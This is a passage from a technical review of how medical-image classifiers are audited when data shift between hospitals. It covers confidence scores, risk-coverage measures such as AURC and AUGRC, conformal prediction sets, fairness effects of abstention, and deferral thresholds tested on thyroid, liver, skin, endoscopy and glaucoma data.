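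Sutariya and Petersen's software lets the auditor set a minimum group size and leaves out any smaller group. This avoids meaningless comparisons, but it excludes the rarest combinations of patient characteristics, for which developers also have the fewest training images. A hospital that uses such a limit should tell its clinicians which groups it could not check, so that they don't assume the classifier's average performance applies to those patients.

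## Benchmarks of selective prediction when the data change

A subgroup audit can identify groups of patients for whom a classifier often fails, but it cannot show whether a particular prediction is wrong. Selective prediction tries to catch individual errors by giving each prediction a confidence score and sending those with low scores to a clinician. To benchmark a score, researchers rank a classifier's predictions by confidence and check whether the wrong ones come last. If they still do when the images come from another hospital, most errors will reach a clinician; otherwise, some will go unflagged.

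### Six kinds of confidence score

The last layer of a diagnostic network gives each possible diagnosis a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by their sum, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The standard confidence score is the highest probability, here 0.67. It is low when the top two diagnoses have similar logits, so it can identify borderline cases. But it does not measure the overall strength of the evidence, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of −3, −4 and −5 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0.

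The probabilities must also add up to 1 across the diagnoses that the developers listed, so a patient with any other disease gets a wrong answer, possibly with high confidence. Liang and colleagues distinguish these errors from mistakes on familiar cases and mistakes on listed diseases in changed images. They argue that a confidence score has to catch all three types together.

Entropy, −Σ p ln p, measures how widely the probabilities are spread. Probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.72, while 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 have an entropy of 0.95, which means lower confidence even though the highest probability is the same. Entropy can therefore distinguish doubt between two diagnoses from doubt among several. But it is calculated from the same probabilities as the highest probability, so it is wrong whenever they are badly wrong. With only two possible answers, it ranks cases in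 the same order as the highest probability.

Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units at each step. In Monte Carlo dropout, developers leave it on after training, run the same image through the network perhaps 30 times, and average the results or measure how much they vary. This can reveal a prediction that depends on a few units, but not a mistake that all the thinned-out versions of the network share. It also requires a network trained with dropout, so a hospital cannot add it to every frozen product.

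An ensemble is a set of networks trained from different random starts. If two networks give a probability of 0.95 and two give 0.05, the average is 0.50, as it would be if all four gave 0.50, but the networks disagree much more. Disagreement tends to be high where the training images did not determine the answer and low where every network learned the same shortcut. Even classifiers built on different encoders can fail together. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found that 11 such classifiers missed many of the same X-rays.

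Distance scores compare an image's features with those of the training images, for example by measuring their distance from the average features of the predicted class. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, explain how these scores could detect changes that softmax confidence misses. One of their networks computes 768 features for each image. At any given point, one direction of change in those features raises the highest softmax probability fastest. A small change in any of the 767 directions at right angles to it leaves the probability almost the same, so an image's features can move away from those of the training images without lowering the network's confidence.

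A distance score can detect that drift, but the softmax probability already captures much of what it measures. Shin and Kim found that comparing an image only with training images from its predicted class, instead of with all the training images, raised the score's AUROC by 5.6 points when the score was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with the softmax probability. Distance scores also miss diseased images that closely resemble healthy ones, because those images don't look unusual.

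Some methods use extra training to learn a confidence score. ConfidNet adds a small network that learns to predict the probability the classifier gives to the correct answer. DeepGamblers adds an output for abstaining and a training loss that favors abstaining on hard cases. Such methods can learn patterns of error that recur in the source cohort, but their training examples don't include new kinds of error that arise at another hospital.

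All six scores are computed from the image, so none can reflect a difference in labelling or disease frequency that leaves the images unchanged.

### A risk-coverage curve from ten predictions

Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions, ranked from most to least confident, and those at ranks 4, 9 and 10 are wrong. Lowering the coverage removes predictions from the bottom of the list.

| Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective error | Wrong answers as a share of all ten cases |
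|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 of 10 | 30% | 30% |
| 90% | 2 of 9 | 22% | 20% |
| 80% | 1 of 8 | 12.5% | 10% |
| 70% | 1 of 7 | 14% | 10% |
| 60% | 1 of 6 | 17% | 10% |
| 50% | 1 of 5 | 20% | 10% |
| 40% | 1 of 4 | 25% | 10% |
| 30% or less | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Deferring the two least confident cases removes two errors, but deferring the next four removes only correct answers, so the selective error doubles from 12.5% to 25%. A hospital that also deferred these four cases for safety would give clinicians extra work without catching the confident error at rank 4.

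A perfect ranking would put the errors at ranks 8, 9 and 10, so the classifier could answer 70% of the cases without a mistake. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the shortfall from a perfect ranking the selective classification gap. Here the error at rank 4 causes the whole gap, which spans coverages from 40% to 70%.

### AURC, AUGRC and a flaw in the usual measure

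AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the average selective error over all coverages. It is 14.1% for the ten predictions. A perfect ranking would give 6.5%, and random confidence scores would give 30% on average, the same as the classifier's error rate. AURC therefore depends on both how often the classifier is wrong and how well the confidence score ranks its errors.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that AURC gives too much weight to the most confident errors, because selective error divides by the number of answers, which is very small when coverage is low. In a list of ten cases, moving an error from rank 2 to rank 1 raises the selective error at 10% coverage from 0% to 100% and adds 10 points to AURC. Moving an error from rank 10 to rank 9 adds only 1.1 points. A measure of ranking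 quality should count the two moves equally, since each is a single swap.

Their alternative divides by all the cases, as in the last column of the table. They call this quantity the generalised risk, and the area under its curve is the AUGRC. It is the rate of silent failures among all patients, averaged over every possible confidence limit. It also follows from two familiar quantities, the accuracy and the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones:

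AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

In the example, the accuracy is 70%, and the right answer ranks above the wrong one in 17 of 21 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.81. The first term is 0.040 and the second is 0.045, so AUGRC is 8.5%. With a perfect ranking, only the second term would remain.

The two measures can disagree about which system is better. Compare two systems that each make ten predictions.

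| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the errors | 1 and 10 | 3, 5 and 7 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| AUROC, right against wrong answers | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 30.3% | 27.5% |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 10.0% | 16.5% |

System B makes more errors and ranks them less well, yet it has the better AURC. Its selective error is lower only at 10% and 20% coverage, and few hospitals would want to run it at those levels.

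Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets, one of them lymph-node tissue from several hospitals. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the six datasets. In one dataset of photographs, the most confident "errors", which had the most effect on the AURC, were ambiguous or mislabelled images. Chest X-ray collections with labels extracted from reports probably contain many such cases, so their AURC results may partly reflect faults in the labels.

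Selective error is still the right measure for a hospital that has already chosen its confidence limit, because a clinician looking at a case the classifier has answered needs to know how often such answers are wrong.

### Nine scores on four medical tasks

The main medical benchmark is by Bungert and colleagues, who compared nine confidence scores on chest X-rays, skin lesions, lung nodules in CT scans and microscope images of cells. The scores were the highest softmax probability, entropy, and various forms of Monte Carlo dropout and learned confidence. They also tested the scores on changed data, either by keeping one hospital's images or certain types of lesion or nodule out of training, or by adding blur, noise and changes in brightness.

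The table gives AURC in per cent for five of the scores. "Familiar" means test images like those used in training.

| | X-rays, familiar | X-rays, new site | Skin, familiar | Skin, new lesion types | Nodules, familiar | Nodules, new types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 15.3 | 23.1 | 0.5 | 49.3 | 6.7 | 12.1 |
| Average softmax with dropout | 14.9 | 22.1 | 0.5 | 49.3 | 5.8 | 11.5 |
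| ConfidNet | 15.1 | 22.8 | 0.6 | 51.1 | 5.8 | 15.7 |
| DeepGamblers | 19.4 | 32.8 | 0.8 | 46.8 | 4.9 | 15.0 |
| DeVries's learned score | 14.7 | 23.5 | 0.8 | 45.5 | 5.0 | 20.2 |

On the new lesion types, every score had an AURC close to 50%, the value expected from guessing between benign and malignant. The network had learned what malignant lesions look like from other diseases, and Bungert and colleagues found that benign lesions of the new types resembled the malignant ones in training. Moving to a new clinic without new lesion types made little difference, with an AURC of 0.8% for the softmax score. The starting AURC of 0.5% is probably so low partly because most lesions in such collections are benign, which makes most of the answers easy.

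DeVries's learned confidence score was 1.7 points better than the softmax probability on familiar nodules but 8.1 points worse on new ones, so a developer who tested it only on source data would have chosen the wrong score. Averaging the softmax probability over dropout runs was the best method overall, but the improvement was small.

A score could also do well under one version of a change and poorly under another. DeVries's score was the best of the nine when Bungert and colleagues held out skin images from a New York cancer centre, but other scores outperformed it when they held out images from Barcelona. On chest X-rays, dropout worsened the ranking when they darkened the images but improved it when they brightened them. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a score that worked at another site will work at its own.

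Bungert and colleagues conclude that no confidence score reliably prevented silent failures, which occurred at substantial rates in three of the four tasks. This conclusion has two limits. A rise in AURC can come from more classifier errors or from a worse ranking by the confidence score, and AURC alone does not show how much each contributed. The benchmark also left out distance scores and ensembles of separately trained networks, so the conclusion does not cover them.

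### What tests from 2025 and 2026 add

Rabanser and Papernot tested ensembles, mostly on photographs. Averaging five networks narrowed the gap to a perfect ranking of cases by confidence more than any other method they tried. Temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged. When there are only two possible answers, temperature scaling cannot change the ranking and affects only how many cases fall below a fixed confidence limit.

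Rabanser and Papernot also tested networks on lymph-node tissue from a hospital that had supplied no training images. On these images, selective accuracy fell further below the ideal curve. This result doesn't show how much of the failure comes from worse ranking, because the gap also depends on the network's accuracy, as Traub and colleagues point out.

The evidence on distance scores is divided. Gogulapati found no benefit on unchanged photographs. Distance alone had an AUROC of 0.82 for detecting errors, compared with 0.92 for the softmax probability, and adding distance to a combination of softmax and entropy lowered its AUROC from 0.92 to 0.88. Shin and Kim had better results on changed photographs using only part of the distance. They removed the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most, then measured each image's distance from training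 images of the predicted class in the remaining directions. Combining this distance with the softmax probability matched or improved the ranking in 382 of 385 tests, with negligible losses in the other three.

The gains were largest where the softmax probability ranked predictions poorly. In two versions of one network, adding distance improved AUROC by 0.42 points for the version with the weaker softmax ranking and by 0.08 points for the other. Even a small improvement would be useful to a hospital if it were safe, but Shin and Kim tested no medical images. Their method also needs the network's internal features and its training images, and a hospital with a sealed commercial product would not have either.

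In *SpatialUQ*, Mahbub, Biswas and colleagues (2026) designed a score for products whose internal workings users can't access. The score measures how far the classifier's average prediction for five enlarged crops of an X-ray differs from its prediction for the whole image. A large difference suggests that the prediction is unreliable. They trained a DenseNet-121 on NIH X-rays and tested the score on X-rays from NIH, Stanford and Hanoi.

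| AUROC for detecting failures | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops against whole image | 0.784 | 0.708 | 0.614 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.664 | 0.599 | 0.764 |
| Combination of scores, fitted on labelled cases | 0.832 | 0.733 | 0.750 |

A hospital in Hanoi that chose between the first two methods by their results at NIH would have picked the worse one. This supports Bungert's finding with newer methods and real changes of hospital. The crops are also poorly suited to small lesions. They detected failures very well for pneumonia (0.98) but worse than chance for nodules (0.37).

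Mahbub and colleagues measured the error over all findings on each X-ray and counted the quarter with the highest error at each site as failures, however well or badly the network did there. "Failure" in these figures therefore doesn't mean a wrong answer. The table shows how well each score ranks X-rays within a site, but not how many silent failures the site would have.

Mahbub and colleagues' results for ordinary confidence at NIH were worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.40 for the highest probability and 0.18 for entropy. They attribute this to overconfidence caused by the way they trained the network, but part of the explanation may simply be how they measured confidence. They took the highest probability over 14 findings, and on a normal X-ray all 14 should be low. Confidence measured this way is therefore low even when the network correctly rules out every finding. Chapagai and colleagues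 measured confidence separately for each finding and found it modestly useful at all three sites.

Reversing the entropy score would have raised its AUROC from 0.18 to 0.82. The combination in the last row could learn this reversal from labelled cases, which is probably why removing entropy hurt it more than removing any other component. A hospital without labels would not know whether to reverse the score.

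Mahbub and colleagues suggest checking the crop score on a small labelled sample before relying on it. The rank correlation between the score and the network's error was 0.52 at NIH, 0.30 at Stanford and 0.03 in Hanoi, and they propose distrusting the score when this correlation is below about 0.15. The check is sensible, but they chose that threshold after seeing only a few datasets.

The newer tests change one conclusion of the 2023 benchmark by showing that ensembles and a carefully chosen distance can improve the ranking. But they don't provide a score that a hospital could trust without testing it locally. The Heidelberg tumour classifier's additional errors at other hospitals were all low-confidence, so a good outcome is possible, but none of these benchmarks can be used to predict which classifiers will behave that way.

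### Conformal sets at other hospitals

Conformal prediction gives each case a set of possible labels rather than a rank. The sets are guaranteed to include the true label at a chosen rate, but only if calibration cases and new patients are exchangeable. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested the method when this condition fails. They trained networks to find tumour in lymph-node tissue from three Dutch hospitals and calibrated the sets on 1,000 image patches. The sets included the true label at the guaranteed rate on new patches from the same hospitals, but less often on patches from two other hospitals.

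The guarantee also failed when only the proportions of tumour and healthy tissue changed, even though the patches came from the original hospitals. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled patches from the new hospitals restored it, but a hospital has to collect these labels, and collect new ones whenever its scanners or patients change enough.

A conformal classifier can also meet its guarantee and still be of little use for deciding which patients to defer. Mehrtens and colleagues describe two ways a two-label classifier could meet a 90% guarantee. In the first, out of every 100 patients, 80 get only the correct label, 10 get only the wrong label and 10 get both. In the second, 10 get only the wrong label and 90 get both. If the hospital deferred every patient with both labels, the second classifier would be wrong about all 10 remaining patients. Mehrtens and colleagues therefore advise against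 using conformal sets to decide which predictions to accept, and recommend methods that control the selective error directly, such as Geifman and El-Yaniv's.

The largest failure reported here comes from tables of patient data, not images. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that prediction sets for kidney disease included the true answer for 97% of patients in the original population but only 22% to 25% in a new one, against a target of 90%. Two of the models gave almost every new patient a single label, so their predictions looked certain even though roughly three in four were wrong. The study recommends monitoring how often the sets include the true answer as a warning of distribution shift. This would be a clear warning, but a hospital can calculate it only after learning the true diagnoses.

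Less dramatic failures are harder to notice because the overall figure stays on target. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) mixed 90% ordinary photographs with 10% corrupted ones. Standard sets included the true label for the intended 90% of all images. The rate was lower for images whose neighbours in feature space the classifier often got wrong. The audited method gave these images larger sets. On the lymph-node images, too, it could meet the overall target while giving larger sets to the less reliable cases.

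In the skin-lesion study by Akhtar and Tanveer, one patient had actinic keratosis confirmed by biopsy. The frozen model ranked an ordinary mole as the most likely diagnosis. An existing conformal method, designed to convey uncertainty, returned two possible diagnoses, neither of them actinic keratosis. A clinician who took the pair as a complete list would have wrongly ruled out actinic keratosis.

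Akhtar and Tanveer found that the worst-protected diagnosis changed with the outside dataset and the encoder, so developers cannot identify it simply by picking the rarest disease in the source cohort. Their method uses source cases to find vulnerable diagnoses, then separate cases to loosen the threshold for including those diagnoses in a set. Across two outside datasets and four encoders, it was the only method tested whose sets included the true label at least 95% of the time both overall and for the worst-protected diagnosis. This is the best conformal result so far on outside medical images. However, some of the protection comes from larger sets, which give clinicians little help when they list nearly every diagnosis.

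### How abstention can widen the gap between groups

The error rate in one group of patients can rise even while the risk-coverage curve for all patients falls. Suppose a classifier is run on 900 patients from a majority group and 100 from a minority group, and defers the 150 cases with the lowest confidence.

| | Majority | Minority | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with no deferral | 855 of 900 (95%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 915 of 1,000 (91.5%) |
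| Deferred | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Correct among answered cases | 789 of 800 (98.6%) | 28 of 50 (56%) | 817 of 850 (96.1%) |

Overall accuracy rises from 91.5% to 96.1%, while accuracy for the minority group falls from 60% to 56%. Minority patients make up 6% of the answered cases but account for two-thirds of the remaining errors. Deferral still helps them, because the number of errors on minority patients that no clinician reviews falls from 40 to 22. But the classifier's answers about these patients are now less reliable, and a clinician who has heard the 96% figure will trust them more.

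In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020; not the Jones who studied biased labels) found this kind of pattern in tests on photographs, text and chest X-rays. They explain it using each prediction's margin, which is the confidence if the prediction is right and the negative of the confidence if it is wrong. Confidence is half the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the model's probability for its chosen answer, so a prediction with p = 0.5 has zero confidence.

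If the classifier defers everything with a confidence below a limit τ, it removes all the margins between −τ and τ. The predictions above τ are the remaining right answers, and those below −τ are the remaining errors. Accuracy among the answered cases is therefore

P(margin ≥ τ) ÷ [P(margin ≥ τ) + P(margin ≤ −τ)].

Whether deferral helps a group depends on how quickly the two tails of its margin distribution shrink as τ increases. Jones and colleagues prove a result for distributions, such as the normal distribution, that are symmetric about their mean and meet a condition on the shape of the left tail. For these, raising τ never lowers the group's accuracy on the cases that aren't deferred if its accuracy without deferral is at least 50%, and never improves it otherwise.

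For example, suppose a group's margins follow a normal distribution with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 1, so the classifier is right about 60% of the time. With τ = 1, accuracy among answered cases rises to 68%. If the mean is −0.25 instead, accuracy starts at 40% and falls to 32%, so the classifier's more confident answers are more likely to be wrong.

The minority group's accuracy in the table started at 60% and still fell, so the group's margins cannot have this symmetric shape. The group must have unusually many confident errors, which stretch the distribution to the left. Jones and colleagues found such a distribution in a group of patients at Stanford.

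Jones and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 to detect pleural effusion using 156,848 chest X-rays. As with pneumothorax, chest tubes and other support devices can serve as a shortcut. Accuracy was lowest for patients who had an effusion but no device, many of whom may be undiagnosed and untreated. Without deferral, the network was right about more than half of these patients, but their margins were skewed to the left. As the confidence threshold was raised, accuracy in this group rose slightly and then fell, while accuracy over all patients improved.

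A group can also fall further behind while its own accuracy rises. To measure this, Jones and colleagues compared the network with a hypothetical neutral system that keeps the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but ignores group when choosing them. In the table, 89% of the right answers and 39% of the wrong ones remain after deferral. Applying those shares to the minority group would raise its accuracy from 60% to 78%, but its accuracy actually fell to 56%. For patients with effusion and no device, the network did worse than the neutral system at every confidence limit.

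Jones and colleagues prove that we should expect this when a group's margins have the same bell-like distribution as everyone else's but shifted lower. Deferral removes the cases with margins nearest zero. These include a large share of the stronger group's errors, but the weaker group has more errors beyond the deferral threshold, which deferral does not remove. Using Monte Carlo dropout as the confidence score gave similar results, so the problem is not specific to softmax.

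The main reply is that if unequal accuracy before deferral causes the problem, developers can try to remove that inequality in training. In the same study, Jones and colleagues retrained the networks with group DRO, a method that minimises the highest average loss of any group. Accuracy without deferral and the margins both became much more similar across groups. Deferral then improved accuracy in every group at close to the neutral rate, though a small gap remained for the chest X-rays.

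The remedy requires group labels for the training images, so developers here would need to know which patients had a support device. Hospitals rarely record this in a form that a training program can use, and developers cannot label a group that nobody has recognised. Jones and colleagues also trained and tested on images from the same source. Yang and colleagues found that networks with small gaps between groups in Boston could have large ones elsewhere, so equal accuracy at the source may not protect patients at another hospital.

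A related problem, described in *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), is that uncertainty tends to concentrate in under-represented groups. A hospital would then defer those patients to a clinician more often, as in the table, where half the minority patients but only a ninth of the majority are deferred. Whether this harms them depends on how good and prompt the clinician's review is, which a test of the classifier alone cannot measure.

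Researchers have designed abstention rules that balance the burden across groups, but according to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), they usually check only broad categories and leave out smaller subgroups. Few tests in medical imaging address the fairness of deferral. According to *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), neither the standard fairness benchmarks nor the benchmarks of cooperation between clinicians and classifiers measure it. A hospital that wants to know whether deferral protects its own minority patients will therefore have to calculate coverage and selective error for each group on its own labelled cases, including those the classifier answered with high confidence.

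## Deferral rules set at one site and applied at another

Researchers can rank a whole test set by confidence and then calculate the error rate at any coverage. A hospital's patients arrive one at a time, so a product needs confidence limits fixed in advance to determine whether each case is deferred. Developers choose those limits using their own patients. At another hospital, the same limits may defer too many or too few cases, and may also select the wrong ones.

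In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues built a deferral rule on one public set of ultrasound images and applied it unchanged to another. Their published counts show where the rule failed.

### A rule with three outcomes

Thyroid nodules are common lumps in the neck, and most are benign. Doctors biopsy suspicious ones by drawing out cells with a fine needle. For each image, the deferral rule suggests no biopsy, recommends a biopsy, or sends the image to a radiologist.

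Each network in an ensemble of five estimates the probability that the nodule is malignant. The rule first measures how much the five disagree, using a quantity called mutual information:

disagreement = H(average of the five probabilities) − average of the five values of H

Here H is the entropy of the two possible answers, malignant and benign. If all five networks give the same probability, the two terms are equal and the disagreement is zero. Probabilities of 0.84, 0.87, 0.90, 0.93 and 0.96 give a disagreement of 0.0105. Sadib and colleagues set the limit so that a chosen share of source images would pass. For 80%, the limit ranged from 0.0065 to 0.0111, so even the mild disagreement in this example would usually send the image to a radiologist.

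Five networks that all output 0.50 agree perfectly, so the rule also needs limits on the average probability. The lower limit is the highest value at which at least 98% of the "no biopsy" recommendations were right on 400 source images reserved for this purpose. The upper limit is the lowest value at which at least 95% of the biopsy recommendations were right. Images between the two limits go to a radiologist. If all five networks make the same confident mistake, the image passes every check.

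The limits were unstable even on images from the source site. When Sadib and colleagues repeated the whole procedure on five different splits of those images, the lower limit ranged from 0.01 to 0.38, the upper limit from 0.55 to 0.92, and the share of images sent to a radiologist from 23% to 39%. Some of the 400-image samples contained few images with a probability low enough to set the lower limit.

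Disagreement also ranked errors on the source data less well than the highest predicted probability did (AURC 0.045 against 0.031). The researchers kept it because their hypothesis was about disagreement, and they tested no other signal on the second dataset.

### The same limits on a second dataset

The source set, TN5000, has 5,000 images, and 71% of them show malignant nodules. The target set, TN3K, has 614 test images, and 38% of them show malignant nodules. AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.79 and calibration error rose from 0.014 to 0.190.

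The next table compares the 80% policy on the two sets. The error rates are calculated from the paper's counts of images with each outcome. An automated answer counts as wrong if it recommends a biopsy for a benign nodule or no biopsy for a malignant one.

| 80% policy | TN5000 (source) | TN3K (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to a radiologist | 1,557 of 5,000 (31%) | 387 of 614 (63%) |
| Biopsy recommended | 3,000, of which 148 benign | 221, of which 83 benign |
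| No biopsy suggested | 443, of which 14 malignant | 6, none malignant |
| Wrong automated answers | 162 of 3,443 (4.7%) | 83 of 227 (37%) |
| Errors the networks would have made on the images sent to a radiologist | 397 of 1,557 (25%) | 121 of 387 (31%) |

The last row is calculated as if the networks had to answer every image, calling a nodule malignant at a probability of 0.50 or more. The rule worked as intended on the source images, where the deferred images would have produced errors at more than five times the rate of the answered ones. On the target images, the answered cases were wrong at least as often as the deferred ones would have been. Radiologists would have received twice the share of images that they did from the source set, and the networks' remaining answers would have been no more reliable than if they had chosen at random which images to answer.

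Part of the reason is that the rule released mostly malignant calls, the kind the networks got wrong more often. With a plain threshold of 0.50, the networks would have called 258 of the target nodules benign, and 84% of those calls would have been right. They would have called 356 malignant, with only 54% right. The rule released six of the benign calls and 221 of the malignant ones.

### Why lower cancer prevalence is not the whole cause

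Lower prevalence explains some of the errors in the target set. The next table lists malignant and benign nodules separately to distinguish the effect of prevalence from other causes. If only prevalence had changed, the figures for each kind of nodule would be the same in both datasets.

| Outcome per 100 nodules of each kind | Malignant, source | Malignant, target | Benign, source | Benign, target |
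|---|---|---|---|---|
| No biopsy suggested | 0.4 | 0 | 30 | 2 |
| Biopsy recommended | 80 | 58 | 10 | 22 |
| Sent to a radiologist | 20 | 42 | 60 | 76 |

The share of benign nodules recommended for biopsy rose from about 10% to 22%, and the rule almost stopped clearing benign nodules. If the source rates had held and only the mix of nodules had changed to that of the target set, the share of nodules sent for review would have risen from 31% to 44%, and the error rate among automated answers from 4.7% to about 12%. In fact, review rose to 63% and the error rate to 37%. Correcting the probabilities for the new prevalence would therefore have left most of the rise in errors.

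### The stricter policy and its caveats

The 80% comparison was a secondary analysis. Before the external test, the researchers had chosen a stricter policy, with a disagreement limit that let through only 50% of source images. On the target set, this policy sent 83.7% of images to a radiologist. The classifier got 22 of the remaining 100 wrong, each time recommending biopsy for a benign nodule.

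Policies labelled as looser did not always reduce review. Raising the target from 50% to 70% and 80% cut the share of cases sent for review to 70% and then 63%, but at 90% and 95% it rose again to 74%. This is probably because the researchers chose new probability limits for each policy. A looser disagreement limit admits more doubtful images, so the upper probability limit has to be stricter to keep 95% of biopsy recommendations correct at the source site. A hospital that asked its supplier for a "looser" setting could therefore have more cases to review.

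No policy produced a "no biopsy" suggestion for a malignant nodule in the target set, but each produced only six such suggestions. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026), a study of programs that work through clinical cases, gives a formula for the lower confidence limit on accuracy. Under this formula, six correct answers out of six give a lower limit of about 69%, and a lower limit of 95% requires at least 52 answers without an error.

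Several other things changed along with the patients. The researchers cropped nodules with rectangular boxes in one dataset and detailed outlines in the other. They trained a new five-network ensemble for the external test, so the source and target figures come from different networks. Both datasets are public collections, and neither has the mix of nodules a clinic would see. The source files do not identify patients, so images of one patient may have been in both the training and test sets, which would inflate the source results. The rule ignores nodule size and medical history, which guide real biopsy decisions, so some of the "wrong" recommendations might be reasonable under clinical guidelines.

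A biopsy would usually reveal the errors in the target set by showing that the nodule was benign, but only after the patient had undergone an unnecessary procedure. A wrong "no biopsy" suggestion would prompt no further test.

### Deferring too much and deferring the wrong cases

A deferral rule can fail at a new site in two ways. If the classifier's confidence falls for all patients but is still lowest on its errors, the original threshold defers too many cases, and lowering it solves the problem. If confidence no longer distinguishes errors from correct answers, the rule defers the wrong cases, and no threshold on the same score can fix that.

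A study of liver scans gives an example of the first failure, though in segmentation, where a program outlines a tumour instead of classifying an image. Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut (2026), in *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, trained three types of network on 103 patients. They used 15 scans from a second source to set confidence limits, then applied those limits to 118 scans from a third.

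| Share of scans kept | Target 70% | Target 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 78% | 66% |
| State-space network | 83% | 70% |
| Transformer | 41% | 32% |

The transformer deferred 59% of scans instead of 30%, while the other two networks deferred fewer than intended. The transformer's confidence limits for the two targets were close together, at 0.802 and 0.822. Many scans therefore had nearly the same confidence, and a small shift could move a large share of them across the limit. With only 15 scans, each limit also depended on one or two patients.

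The transformer's ranking was still useful. Its outlines overlapped much better with the experts' on the scans it kept (0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1) than on all 118 scans (0.22). It missed the tumour completely in 4% of the kept scans, compared with 22% of all scans. A hospital could have recovered some of the lost coverage by lowering the limit, but there would have been more failures. The other two networks had the opposite problem. At the 70% target, the state-space network kept more scans than planned and missed the tumour completely in 18% of them.

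*Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* (Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues, 2026) reports both failures in one classifier. The researchers developed it to distinguish four diagnoses, mainly using images from dermatoscopes (magnifying instruments for examining skin). When they applied it with the same deferral limits to smartphone photographs from Brazil, the share of cases it answered fell from 32.4% to 11.5%, and the error rate among those answers rose from 2.1% to 7.0%.

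Loosening the limit would not have restored the original performance. With the loosest limit tested, the classifier answered 34% of the phone images, about the same share it had originally answered at the source, but 12.7% of those answers were wrong. The rule still removed many errors, since about 34% of the classifier's predictions on all phone images were wrong. But it filtered them much less effectively than before, and the AUROC of the classifier's confidence for detecting errors had fallen from 0.82 to 0.70.

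The choice of confidence score also mattered more on the phone images than in the source tests. The rule combined four signals, including confidence, entropy and the size of a conformal set. Confidence alone did just as well at the source, with an error rate of 1.9%, but on the phone images it let the classifier answer only 7.4% of cases, and 14.3% of those answers were wrong.

Here, too, differences in disease frequency explained only part of the classifier's lower performance on the phone images. Basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, made up 5% of the source images and 61% of the phone images. When Shakir and colleagues drew equal numbers of each diagnosis from both sets, the gap in the classifier's average F1 score shrank from 19 points to 15. They did not repeat the deferral test on these balanced samples, so the effect of disease frequency on deferral is unknown.

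### Which errors remain among the answered cases

A falling error rate can hide the more dangerous kind of mistake. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained five networks to recognise abnormal images of the digestive tract. They used 837 images of one resolution for development and tested on 5,909 images of other resolutions from the same collection. AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.99 when they split the collection at random. This was a stress test, not a test at a second hospital, and the small training set probably explains part of the drop in AUROC.

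When the networks answered only the quarter of test images on which they were most confident, accuracy rose from 68% to 85%. Most of the improvement was on normal images. Among the answered images, specificity reached 98.5% but sensitivity was only 61%, so the networks labeled 39% of the abnormal images as normal. These figures imply that more than nine in ten of the remaining errors were missed abnormalities.

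Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues chose the most confident quarter by ranking the test images, so they did not test a confidence limit set at another site. *Self-supervised 3D deep learning on preoperative contrast-enhanced computed tomography* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a more successful example, but it did not test such a limit either. Its model predicted from CT scans whether oesophageal cancer had spread to at least three lymph nodes, which was about equally common at the development hospital (28%) and the second hospital (30%). At the second hospital, AUROC was 0.86 and calibration error was 0.053. Deferring the least certain 30% of patients there raised AUROC to about 0.905.

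Even there, sensitivity at the fixed operating threshold fell from 77% on held-out patients from the development hospital to 58% at the second hospital. It was also 57% on later patients from the development hospital, so the move between hospitals probably did not cause the drop. The 77% figure came from only 26 patients with the condition and may have been too high.

### New thresholds from local labels

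A hospital that labels some of its own images can choose a new threshold, but the benefit depends on how well the classifier still ranks patients. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026) trained 45 networks to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, in photographs of the back of the eye. They trained each network on one of three public datasets and tested it on the other two. Mean AUROC fell from 0.91 on the source dataset to 0.70 on the others. They then chose a new threshold using a tenth of the target images (48 to 70 photographs) and tested it on the rest.

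| Average over networks | Source threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 73% | 61% |
| Specificity | 51% | 67% |
| Balanced accuracy | 61.6% | 63.9% |

The new threshold mostly exchanged one kind of error for another. More labels would probably not have helped much. If the scores of healthy and diseased patients follow bell curves of equal width, no threshold can raise balanced accuracy above about 65% when the AUROC is 0.70.

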